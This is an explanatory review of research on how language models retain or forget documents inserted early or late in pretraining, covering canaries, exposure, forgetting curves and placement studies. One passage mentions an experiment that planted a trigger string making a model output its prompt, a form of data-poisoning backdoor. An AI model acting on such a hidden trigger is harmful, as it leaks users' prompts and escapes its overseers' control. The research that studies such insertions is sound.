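# How language models retain or forget documents seen early and late in pretraining

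## What does it mean for a language model to forget a document?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the network's billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets these weights using trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, in which most documents appear only once. Each document shifts the weights slightly. Training may then make more than a million further updates, each of which shifts the same weights again. The model has forgotten a document when these later updates have undone its effect, so that the model gives the same outputs it would have given if it had never been trained on the document.

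The older term "catastrophic forgetting" refers to a network losing a whole skill when it goes on to train on a different task. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from forgetting a single example. A model can lose every trace of one training text while staying good at the task, or get worse at the task while the trace remains detectable. Under the paper's definition, an example is forgotten if, a given number of updates after it last appeared, a test for whether it was in the training data succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. For example, if the test does no better than chance after 10,000 updates, the example counts as forgotten at that distance. Whether an example counts as forgotten therefore depends on the test, and a more sensitive test may detect a trace that a weaker one missed.

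### A training run from the first update to the last

For each update, the software takes a batch of text, computes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and works out which way to nudge every weight so as to raise those probabilities. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is the direction in which the model's prediction error grows fastest, so the update rule subtracts it. Modern optimisers also mix in gradients from earlier batches.

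*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the long first stage, the version with 7 billion weights was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or roughly 1.4 million updates. A web page of 1,000 tokens makes up about one four-thousandth of a batch. The learning rate rose from zero to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 updates (the warm-up), then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that peak.

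Midtraining came next, on 100 billion tokens of selected text with much more mathematics, code and question answering. The learning rate restarted at about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and fell linearly to zero. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers use this stage to add new domains or to lengthen the texts a model can handle. The Olmo team trained on longer texts in a separate, short stage of another 50 billion tokens. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the previous Olmo generation, lowering the learning rate to zero also evened out differences between runs with different peak learning rates. Their loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, had drifted apart during pretraining but was equivalent by the end of midtraining.

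Pretraining produces a base model, which continues texts but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one through supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check. Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The Olmo team published all of its checkpoints together with the data, so an outsider can load the model from some point in pretraining and continue training with one thing changed.

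### Insertion experiments and twin runs

In an insertion experiment, researchers add documents at chosen points in a training run and then measure their effect. The documents are often invented, because the training data may contain other copies of a real one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used GPT-4 to write passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training batches of an early OLMo model as its pretraining resumed from a checkpoint. In one version of the experiment, they inserted each passage once. In others, they inserted it ten times, 100 updates apart, either word for word or in paraphrase.

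In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their models from scratch and tried to make the inserted texts look like ordinary data. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched a text they planned to insert. Their software then placed each new text between two documents in a training sequence and trimmed the sequence to its original length without cutting into the insertion. Even with some texts repeated 256 times, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus.

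Each of the main Hubble models with insertions has a twin run, a model trained the same way without them. Without a twin run, researchers can mistake a model's ability to complete a text for memory of it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, pretrained a model, collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could produce from the first, deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them, because near-duplicates had survived the deletion and some sequences were predictable. When they instead removed every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the retrained model still completed about 1%, including text that counted upwards in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran a similar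 test on their own model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) puts the comparison into a formula:

memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still starts from the same definition. The definition averages over many models because two training runs differ by chance alone. Training that many models is unaffordable at pretraining scale, so researchers use a single pair, or less. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments within one training run of 100,000 updates and used an existing model, OLMo-2-1B, as the comparison model for all ten.

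Chang and colleagues measure how much a model retains from a passage it trains on once. The initial gain is the rise in the log probability of some phrase from just before the model trains on the passage to its highest point in the next 50 updates. Retention is the share of that gain left after further training. If the log probability of the phrase goes from −12 to −8 and later falls to −11, the gain is 4 and retention is 25%. A forgetting curve plots retention against the amount of training since the passage last appeared.

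This baseline is the model before exposure rather than a twin trained without the passage. If ordinary training would have raised the phrase's log-probability from −12 to −11 anyway, the passage itself had no lasting effect, and the 25% comes entirely from other training. Using invented facts should keep this background improvement small but can't eliminate it, because a model that is still improving also gets better at predicting the grammar and stock phrasing around a fact.

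### Canaries and exposure

The cleanest text to insert is one that a model could not predict from general skill alone. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) called such texts canaries, after the canary in a coal mine. One of their canaries was "The random number is 281265017". Knowing English helps a model predict the first four words but not the nine digits.

Raw probability would still be a poor guide to memorisation. Any decent model of English finds "Mary had a little lamb" likelier than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. So Carlini and colleagues compared each canary with its own siblings, all the other numbers that could have filled the same slot. They ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave them and defined

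exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) candidates. If the true secret ranks first, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20. If it ranks 1,024th, which is in the top tenth of a percent, its exposure is 20 − 10 = 10. Exposure rises by one each time the rank halves. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that a model that never saw the canary would typically rank it about halfway down the list, where exposure is about 1. In effect, ranking the canary against the other candidates takes the place of training a second model without it.

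Exposure reaches its maximum once the secret ranks first, though, so it cannot show further memorisation or slight forgetting. One of Carlini and colleagues' canaries ranked first at every pass through the data after the tenth, but a finer estimate of exposure, which also accounts for the canary's margin over the runners-up, was lower at the fortieth pass than at the tenth. Ranking first also does not mean that the model will produce the secret. The number quoted above ranked first out of a billion candidates, yet the likeliest digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a program that always chose the likeliest digit would have got the first digit wrong.

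Researchers still use canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in fine-tuning data at OpenAI and found that the measurement for one canary depended on the other canaries in the data. Codes that appeared twice scored well above the baseline when the data also held codes repeated up to 64 times, but fell to the baseline when every code appeared only twice. Pretraining studies have found little sign of such interactions. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one kind of inserted text, and got the same results as with all the kinds mixed together. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. The difference may arise because fine-tuning on near-identical records is very unlike pretraining on web text. Still, a study that inserts thousands of similar documents at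 once has reason to check whether they affect one another's results.

### Probability, extraction, recall and behaviour

A canary contains a secret and nothing else. Ordinary documents have content that a model might use, and for them there are several things to test. A trait document, meaning a text that describes how an AI system behaves or what it values, shows the range. Here is an invented one:

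Tessel, the assistant that Corran Software runs for pharmacies, corrects itself before anyone asks. Last spring it gave a pharmacist in Leith the wrong dose conversion. Its next message began by identifying the mistake, giving the right figure and listing the labels to reprint.

| Measure | Test for the Tessel document |
|---|---|
| Probability of the text | Compare the log probability of the passage in the model and in its twin |
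| Verbatim extraction | Supply the first sentence, take the likeliest token each time, and see whether the rest comes out word for word |
| Recall in new words | Ask what Corran's pharmacy assistant does after giving out a wrong figure |
| Behaviour | After post-training, let the model come upon an error in its own earlier answer, and count how often it reports the error unprompted |

Measuring loss and testing verbatim extraction can give different results. In the larger Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had detectably lower loss, but a difference in verbatim extraction appeared only at sixteen insertions. A researcher who tested only extraction would have concluded that the passages inserted four times were forgotten or never learned.

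Recall is even less consistent. Wei and colleagues found that a model may keep one fact from a biography and lose another from the same text. Their models also memorised chat logs, but when given a username, they did barely better than chance at choosing that user's persona from ten options. When asked instead for the username that fitted a persona, they scored 34% at best. Chang and colleagues saw the largest initial gain on sentences copied from the inserted passage, a smaller one on paraphrases, and the smallest on probes that required combining several sentences. So a model may fail to answer a reworded question about Tessel while still assigning the passage an unusually high probability.

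Behaviour is furthest removed from the document's text, but inserted data can still change it. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, trained a model to output the contents of its prompt whenever a trigger string appeared. Their data taught that response directly, however, whereas the Tessel passage only describes another assistant's habit. A model trained on next-token prediction can learn to describe Tessel without acting like it. A change in behaviour could also outlast any recall of the passage. Because the behavioural test comes after post-training, another stage of training separates the document from the measurement.

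### What changes when a document moves later

A document's placement is the point or stage of pretraining at which it is inserted. Wei and colleagues studied placement by training six models, with insertions confined to one half or one quarter of pretraining. Differences between such models are easy to misread because moving a document changes at least three things at once.

A document seen later in training has less training after it. In the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 run, a document one tenth of the way into pretraining was followed by about 5.5 trillion tokens before post-training, while one halfway through midtraining was followed by 100 billion.

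The learning rate at exposure also differs, and later does not always mean lower. It was close to its peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ at that one-tenth mark and down to 3 × 10⁻⁵ at the end of pretraining. Then midtraining began and it jumped back up. Moving a document from the last update of pretraining to the first of midtraining would have multiplied the learning rate by about seven, with the model practically unchanged. (Batches were also half as large in midtraining, so the document's share of its batch would have doubled.)

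Finally, a model late in pretraining has already trained on trillions of tokens. It could plausibly learn a new fact more easily than a model early in pretraining, or less easily because its weights have settled in ways that make new facts harder to add.

The practical advice depends on which of these causes the forgetting. If the cause is the training that follows, a developer can place documents late or repeat them. If it is the learning rate when the model sees the document, the learning rate schedule matters more than the document's position in training, and a document could be retained better if it appears early in midtraining than at the end. If it is the model's maturity, neither approach addresses the problem directly.

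Chang and colleagues partly separated these factors. They inserted the same passages at checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and measured the initial gain before much further training could reduce it. They then repeated the comparison with the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints, so that the checkpoints differed mainly in maturity. In both comparisons, the gain was not significantly larger at later checkpoints. This result concerns how much a model learns from a passage, not how long it retains it. The Hubble placement runs let all three factors vary and test the finished model, so a developer can use them to predict the effect of moving data but not to identify its cause. The cause is equally unclear when a trait document is moved from pretraining to midtraining, because the surrounding text changes as well as the other three factors.

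## How fast does a document fade after the model has seen it?

Forgetting is quick at first and then slows down. In one experiment, a 7-billion-weight model kept about a third of its initial gain on some invented passages 1,000 updates after last seeing them. If the trend had continued, about a tenth would have remained after 10,000 updates. Three insertion studies, from 2022, 2024 and 2026, measured this loss on very different models and texts, and a later 2026 study checks the shape of the curve.

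### Canaries that fade within 10,000 updates

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an example seen early in training leaves a lasting trace by influencing the direction of later training, or whether later updates outweigh its effect. They trained models in pairs, one with some extra examples and one without, and then continued training both on ordinary data. As training went on, they kept testing whether an attacker could still tell which model had seen the extra examples.

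They added the examples in two ways. In INJECT, the model trains on ordinary data up to a chosen update, trains briefly on the extra examples, and then goes back to ordinary data. This resembles large-scale pretraining, where most documents appear once. In POISON, the extra examples are in the dataset from the start, so the model sees them on every pass until the researchers remove them. This design suits small datasets that a model goes through many times. It also resembles fine-tuning, where the earlier data stop appearing. The two designs gave similar forgetting curves on an image task where the model saw each example ten times.

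The language model in the study had 110 million weights and trained for 83,216 updates on C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers used INJECT to add a batch of 4,096 canaries, which are strings of random tokens, 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through training. Each batch contained 256 different canaries, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Their exposure, which depends on how a canary ranks against the alternatives, reached about 2, then fell back to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 updates, about an eighth of the run.

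An exposure of 2 means only that a canary ranked in the top quarter of the alternatives, so the model had never memorised these strings well. A speech-recognition model in the same study had memorised its canaries much better. These were recordings of a synthetic voice reading random words, and the model trained for 50,000 updates on a dataset containing 20 copies of each. After the researchers removed them, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 updates, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. It fell only to about 2 over another 40,000 updates, so 70% of the drop came in the first fifth of the period after removal.

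Repetition slowed forgetting in all three kinds of model tested. In an image classifier, the attack's precision on images seen ten times took about 20,000 updates to fall below 70%. Even then, it was higher than the precision on images seen once, only 200 updates earlier. The classifier also took longer to forget hard images, meaning those that a fully trained model still predicts badly. Its size and overall learning rate had little effect on how fast it forgot.

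A sudden drop in the learning rate did affect how fast images faded. When the image classifier's learning rate fell to a tenth of its previous value, images inserted just before the drop faded much more slowly than those inserted just after it. The update from an image inserted before the drop uses ten times the learning rate of later updates, so they are less able to cancel its effect. For about two passes through the data after the drop, new images faded unusually fast, which Jagielski and colleagues suspect was a temporary instability. The learning rate usually falls gradually in language model training, so neighbouring examples would not show such a sharp contrast.

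### What an observer could still detect

Whether a trace has disappeared also depends on what the observer knows. An observer who has the full training data and the exact order of the batches can repeat the training run twice, once with a given example and once without, and check which copy matches the real model. When Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier, the observer was right 97% of the time, even dozens of passes after the model had last seen the example. The researchers attributed the remaining errors to small random differences in GPU calculations. For an observer who didn't know the batch order, the signal faded steadily.

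So the example had changed the weights for good, but the change became hard to recognise among the effects of other data. Jagielski and colleagues proved a version of this for a much simpler task, in which gradient descent estimates the average of some random data. Two runs start from the same point and take their first step on opposite examples, v and −v. Both then continue on random samples. After k steps, the gap between the two distributions of possible results (their Rényi divergence of order α) satisfies

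gap ≤ (2α / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Σ describes how the data vary, and the last factor is larger the more unusual v is, so the upper limit on the gap starts higher for unusual examples. Doubling the number of later steps halves this limit, but the actual gap may shrink faster.

The same paper includes a case where one example has a permanent effect that even an ordinary observer can detect. It uses k-means, a method that sorts points into a fixed number of groups. The data form three clusters, but the method is limited to two groups, so it has to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single outlier can change which neighbour it picks, and adding more data afterwards does not reverse the choice. An attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been in the data. Jagielski and colleagues built this dataset to produce the effect, and their neural networks did not behave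 this way. Still, the case shows that more training will not always erase the effect of an example that moves the model to a different stable solution.

### A straight line in logarithmic time

Random tokens are unusual training text, and a model with 110 million weights is very small by current standards. Chang and colleagues instead used readable passages about fictional entities and an OLMo model with 7 billion weights. At each of their three checkpoints, they inserted 40 passages once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 ten times in different paraphrases. After 1,000 updates, they stopped inserting passages and trained for another 1,500 updates on ordinary data.

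Their term for the initial gain is effectivity, and their term for retention is retainability. If ℓ is the log probability of a phrase that the passage teaches, then

retainability after t updates = (ℓ at t updates after the last peak − ℓ before the first insertion) / (ℓ at the last peak − ℓ before the first insertion)

With ten insertions, retainability therefore measures how much is left of the whole accumulated gain rather than of the last increase alone.

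The peak comes some updates after the insertion because the optimiser uses momentum, blending each new gradient into a running average of earlier ones. In this setup, each update kept 90% of the old average, so a passage's share in it shrank to about half a percent of its initial size after 50 updates (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), which is why the team looked for the peak within that window. Bordt and Pawelczyk later saw a similar delay when they inserted whole batches of ordinary text into their run. The model predicted a batch best about 25 updates after training on it, and its loss then rose back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch.

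When Chang and colleagues plotted average retention against the logarithm of the number of updates since the peak, the points fell close to a straight line:

retention at t₂ − retention at t₁ ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant a is the steepness of the line, so a larger value means faster forgetting. For the model with 7 billion weights, the values at the three checkpoints were:

| Passages inserted | Test | 170B tokens | 500B tokens | 1.5T tokens |
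|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for word, ten times | Sentence from the passage | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Word for word, ten times | Reworded sentence | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Word for word, ten times | Combining several sentences | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Ten paraphrases | Sentence from the passage | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Ten paraphrases | Reworded sentence | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Ten paraphrases | Combining several sentences | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

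In this equation, retention falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, and it eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but under a power law retention would be proportional to t⁻ᵇ for some constant b. It would shrink without ever reaching zero, and its graph would be straight only if both axes were logarithmic.

Using the table also requires the base of the logarithm, which the equation doesn't specify. The paper's appendix lists the points where the fitted lines reach zero, in "log(Tokens)". For copied sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, with passages inserted word for word, that point is 11.02. With a natural logarithm, the gain would vanish after e^11.02 ≈ 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of one batch. In base 10, it would vanish after about 105 billion tokens, or roughly 25,000 updates of 4.19 million tokens each. The base must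 therefore be 10, so a is the share of the initial gain that the model loses each time the number of updates grows tenfold.

With a = 0.25 and a zero point of 25,000 updates, whose logarithm is 4.40, the line becomes

retention ≈ 0.25 × (4.40 − log₁₀ t)

This gives 60% after 100 updates, 35% after 1,000 and 10% after 10,000, so the model loses as much between updates 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000. At t = 1 the formula gives 110%, close to the 100% that defines the peak, which is some reassurance about the base. But the team followed the passages for only 1,500 updates, when the formula gives about 31%, so its predictions for how that remainder fades are extrapolation.

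### Duplicates, paraphrases and the learning rate

Repeating a passage word for word raised its probability more than showing the model ten paraphrases, even when the test questions were worded differently from the passage. But about 1,000 updates after the final insertion, the two conditions had reached similar levels. The decay constant is lower for paraphrases in seven of the nine comparisons in the table.

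Chang and colleagues use this result to explain why removing duplicates from training data tends to improve models. They argue that duplicates strengthen the model's memory of exact wording most, while its more general grasp of the content fades faster. However, the gains from word-for-word copies and paraphrases ended at the same level. The decay constants differ because the copies' gain started higher and so lost a larger share, not because the paraphrases left the model with more knowledge by the end of the measurement.

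With duplicates, the last checkpoint forgot more slowly than the first because its learning rate was lower. In the table, the constant for copied sentences falls from 0.26 to 0.20 as the model matures, but the learning rate also falls, from 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ at the first checkpoint to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ at the last. When the team gave all three checkpoints the same constant learning rate, along with smaller batches to save computing power, the values were 0.29, 0.30 and 0.35, and forgetting no longer slowed as the model matured.

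Cutting batches from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the initial gain larger, as expected when the passage makes up more of the batch, but the gain faded faster. For copied sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the zero point fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion.

Most of that 37-fold difference comes from counting in tokens rather than updates, though Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches help a model retain what it learns. A small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens as a large one, so 2.8 billion tokens is about 10,800 small-batch updates, compared with 25,000 for the large batches. Counted in updates, the gain disappears only about 2.3 times sooner with small batches. The optimiser's running averages also started afresh in the small-batch test, which made the first updates unstable. When comparing forgetting curves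 between models, it helps to check whether the horizontal axis shows tokens or updates.

### How often does a fact have to come back?

If a gain really falls to zero, the probability of a fact that appears too rarely can never build up, because the model loses each increase before the fact appears again. The learnability threshold, as Chang and colleagues call it, is the longest interval between appearances that still lets the probability build up. In the worked example, it would be about 105 billion tokens, so the fact would have to appear at least 56 or so times, evenly spaced, in a run of 5.93 trillion tokens, the length of Olmo 3's pretraining. For sentences copied from passages shown in paraphrase, the line reaches zero later, at about 234 billion tokens.

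The idea would explain why language models are poor at obscure facts. It would also explain why larger and more varied datasets help, because more facts would come up often enough to accumulate. Chang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and will vary with how many related facts the data contain.

A bigger problem is that the threshold depends on a part of the curve that the study did not measure. A line that is straight for 1,500 updates might still flatten out before it reaches zero. Each appearance would then leave a small permanent residue, so even a rare fact would slowly build up. A true power law would have the same consequence. The two curves predict similar retention of a passage over the next thousand updates, but very different retention over the next million.

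Even if there is a threshold, a fact that appears just often enough to reach it may still be far from usable. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four of the same fictional texts, generated 10,000 paraphrases of each and inserted them into a run of 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 updates, their software measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers to some questions about the texts, then inserted more paraphrases if it was below target and fewer if it was above. By the end of the run, the software had inserted about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003% of the training data, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The target rose steadily through the run, so 6.5 million tokens isn't the minimum the model needed, but it is still far more than one passage every 100 billion tokens.

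### One passage in 32 training runs

Chang and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier state, while Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, compared complete training runs that differed in one sequence of one batch. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights from scratch 32 times, each time on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At update 200 of 9,536, just as the learning rate reached its peak, they replaced one of the batch's 256 sequences with one containing a 194-token passage.

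In eight runs, the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, the drummer who stood in for Ringo Starr on a Beatles tour in 1964 and whose full name appears four times in the training data. In another eight, it was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist. Eight more runs received random characters, and the last eight had no insertion. All four versions used the same eight random seeds, which fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so runs with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until the insertion.

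Fifty updates later, the models that had seen the Nicol passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the Harrington passage, by 0.044 nats per token. The models that had seen the Harrington passage predicted that one better, by 0.039 nats. (Nats are natural-log units, so a gain of 0.04 makes each token about 4% more probable on average.) Both effects appeared for all eight seeds. At the end of training, the differences were −0.009 nats for Nicol and +0.010 for Harrington, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

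How much this result shows depends on the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that an experiment of this size would detect 80% of the time. For the Nicol passage it was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the initial gain, so the experiment would probably have missed the gain even if the models had forgotten none of it. For the Harrington passage it was 0.025 nats, so Speck and Shepard would very likely have detected the full gain of 0.039 nats had it persisted, but they could easily have missed half of it. If the line from Chang and colleagues' worked example applied to Speck and Shepard's much smaller model, about 11% of the Harrington gain would have been left by the end. That is 0.004 nats, a sixth of what the experiment could reliably detect. The result therefore rules out full retention of the Harrington passage but doesn't distinguish a small remaining gain from none.

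Speck and Shepard isolated the effect of a passage by comparing models that had seen different passages. The inserted sequence was 1,024 tokens long and identical in all three versions apart from the passage. The choice of comparison mattered because using the runs without any insertion would have shown a shift of 0.052 nats at the end of training on a passage that the model had never seen. They attribute this shift to a drift that all the runs with insertions shared.

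As the passage's effect on predictions faded, the weights of the run with the insertion moved further from those of its twin. Fifty updates after the insertion, when the effect on predictions was still clear, the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights was only about 1.4 units. It had nearly reached its final value of 235 by the middle of training. That final distance was 44% of the 533 units separating two runs with different seeds at the end of training. It was about the same whether the inserted text was prose or random characters, so the distance alone could not be used to tell what the passage had contained.

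Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier between pairs of finished models. They moved in small steps from one model's weights to the other's, tested each intermediate model on unseen text, and recorded the largest rise in loss above a straight line between the two finished models' losses. The barrier was 4.93 nats between runs with different seeds and 0.15 nats, or 3% as high, between a run and its twin. Despite the distance between them, the twins had reached closely related solutions, unlike in the k-means case, where one example pushes the method into a different solution. The barrier was the study's planned measure, and it did not detectably differ between the Nicol and Harrington runs. The researchers added the tests on the passages later and call them exploratory.

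### Real documents, seen once

All three studies found an effect just after exposure that had shrunk or become undetectable by the last measurement. They differ in how far their results apply to ordinary pretraining. The canaries and fictional passages had almost nothing in common with the rest of the training data, so later documents could not refresh what the model had learned from them, whereas a real document usually shares facts and phrases with others. Jagielski and colleagues' language model and Speck and Shepard's were also small, with under 130 million weights each, and Speck and Shepard inserted their passage only 2% of the way through training. Chang and colleagues used a much larger model but tracked it for the shortest time, and their decay constants come from passages that it had seen ten times.

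In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens and 23,852 updates, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents. As a control, they used the official run with the same seed. Their main results cover 4,832 scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that the model saw once. Before training, they searched the earlier data for overlaps of 40 words or more with these documents.

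A coin flip decided which document in each pair of similar documents went into the training data, and the other was held out. This guarded against the kind of drift that Speck and Shepard noticed. Held-out scientific papers still had a log-probability 0.042 nats per token higher under the model than under its twin, because the model had trained on other papers like them. Including a paper in the data added only another 0.023 nats per token.

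Banaei and colleagues found that 68% of the measured peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. This looks slower than the forgetting in Chang and colleagues' experiment, but Banaei and colleagues could only test checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. Their first reading came an average of 495 updates after the insertion, so the true peak was higher than the measured one and the share retained was lower.

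Chang and colleagues' line gives a rough idea of the correction. It is at 43% after 495 updates, so a first measurement at that point would miss more than half of the gain. As a share of what remains at that point, the line predicts 72% after 1,500 updates, 41% after 5,000 and 15% after 14,000, which is very close to what Banaei and colleagues found. Some of the agreement must be luck. The OLMo 2 model is a seventh the size of the one Chang and colleagues used, its batches hold half as many tokens, and its learning rate was falling to zero, which should slow forgetting towards the end. Still, the documents were real, the model saw each of them once, and the measurements run about ten times further than the 1,500 updates behind the original line, though not to the 25,000 at which that line would reach zero.

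## Does a finished model retain late documents better than early ones?

By the end of training, a model has had hundreds of thousands of updates in which to forget some documents and only a few in which to forget others. If it initially learned every document equally well, it would retain the latest ones best, but the first large test of this idea found no sign of that pattern.

### Memorised sequences spread evenly through training

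For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a public collection of English text. They also published the order of the training data. They expected the models to memorise late sequences more often than early ones, because the models would have had less time to absorb them into a more general representation of text.

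To check, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorised sequences in each successive group of 512 training sequences. If a model is equally likely to memorise a sequence wherever it appears in training, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently and at a constant rate. With an average of ten memorised sequences per group, for example, about 96% of groups would contain between 4 and 16.

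The counts for the 12-billion-weight models fitted a Poisson distribution very well, whether or not the Pile's near-duplicates had been removed. Biderman and colleagues concluded that a developer can't stop a model from memorising a text by putting it at the beginning or end of training. They suggested putting sensitive texts at the beginning anyway, because the developer might then notice the memorisation before the run ended.

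A good Poisson fit doesn't rule out a mild trend, because it depends only on the overall distribution of counts, not on which part of training each count came from. If the average rose steadily from 9 memorised sequences per group at the start to 11 at the end, the standard deviation of the counts would be less than 2% larger than with a constant average of 10, which is hard to see on a plot. But Biderman and colleagues also found roughly equal numbers of memorised sequences between checkpoints, so a strong trend is unlikely.

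The bigger problem is probably the demand for an exact match, as Potts (2026) argues in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*. A model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts the same as one that gets none right, so the test misses smaller differences in probability. A later study of an OLMo model found that training order mattered most in the opening tokens of a sequence, which Potts had first suspected were the wrong place to look. Repeated text may also have blurred the result. If a passage occurs in hundreds of places in the Pile, the position of any one copy is weak evidence of when the model learned it.

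### Insertions confined to part of training

Wei and colleagues controlled how many times they inserted particular texts into the training data of their Hubble models. They used book and Wikipedia passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, and randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts assigned 0 copies served as the comparison group. The eight main models covered every combination of size (about 1 or 8 billion weights), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and whether the texts were inserted.

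For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker on nearly every test when the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. The longer run had 238,500 updates rather than 48,000, so a text with 256 copies appeared about every 930 updates instead of every 190. The model therefore had about five times as long to forget each copy before it saw the next.

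Even in the longer training run, inserting many copies of a passage had a clear effect. Wei and colleagues compared passages they had inserted from little-known books with passages they had left out from the same kind of book. In random pairings, where chance would give 50%, the larger model had a lower loss on the inserted passage 54% of the time after one copy, 56% after four, 73% after 16 and 99.6% after 64.

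The team trained six models, each with 1 billion weights and on 100 billion tokens, and varied when the texts were inserted. One model received them only in the first half of training, one only in the second half, and the other four each in a single quarter. By the end of training, the model that received them in the first quarter had not memorised them. The model that received them in the last quarter had memorised more than a model with the same copies spread over the whole run, and more of the texts could be extracted from it.

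Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show that memorisation of Wikipedia passages and news sentences with 256 copies each rose while the insertions continued, peaked once the model had seen them all, and then declined. So the first-quarter model did memorise its texts, then lost them over the remaining 36,000 updates.

Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training, which Biderman and colleagues had said would not help. A developer who wants a model to retain a text would put it late in training.

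Confining the copies to a quarter of training also puts them closer together. With 256 copies, a text appeared about every 47 updates in the last-quarter model, compared with every 190 when the copies were spread evenly. Some of the last-quarter model's advantage over the evenly spread model could come from this closer spacing rather than the late placement. The comparison between the first and last quarters doesn't have this problem, because the spacing is the same in both.

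The model retained the late texts far better than the early ones, even though the learning rate should have favoured the early texts. The rate followed a cosine curve from a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ down to 4 × 10⁻⁵. It was still about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ at the end of the first quarter but about 1 × 10⁻⁴ at the start of the last, so each exposure to the late texts moved the weights less. Each placement had only one run, at the smaller of the two model sizes, so these experiments can't show how the gap changes with scale.

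### Traces of training order

Testing for memorisation one text at a time can miss effects that show up in an average over many texts. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, looked for such effects so that a developer could tell whether someone else's model was built from the developer's own. Training data are usually shuffled randomly, so a model built independently should not tend to assign higher probability to later sequences from the developer's training run than to earlier ones.

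Their main test calculates a rank correlation:

ρ = rank correlation of (log probability under the tested model − log probability under a reference model) with position in training

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The reference model corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. It works best if it was trained on nearly the same data in a different order, and it reduces the amount of text needed about tenfold.

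The researchers tested models from five families, whose training data ranged from 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. They typically found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, the later of two randomly chosen training sequences would have the higher corrected probability only about 53% of the time, and at 0.001, 50.03% of the time.

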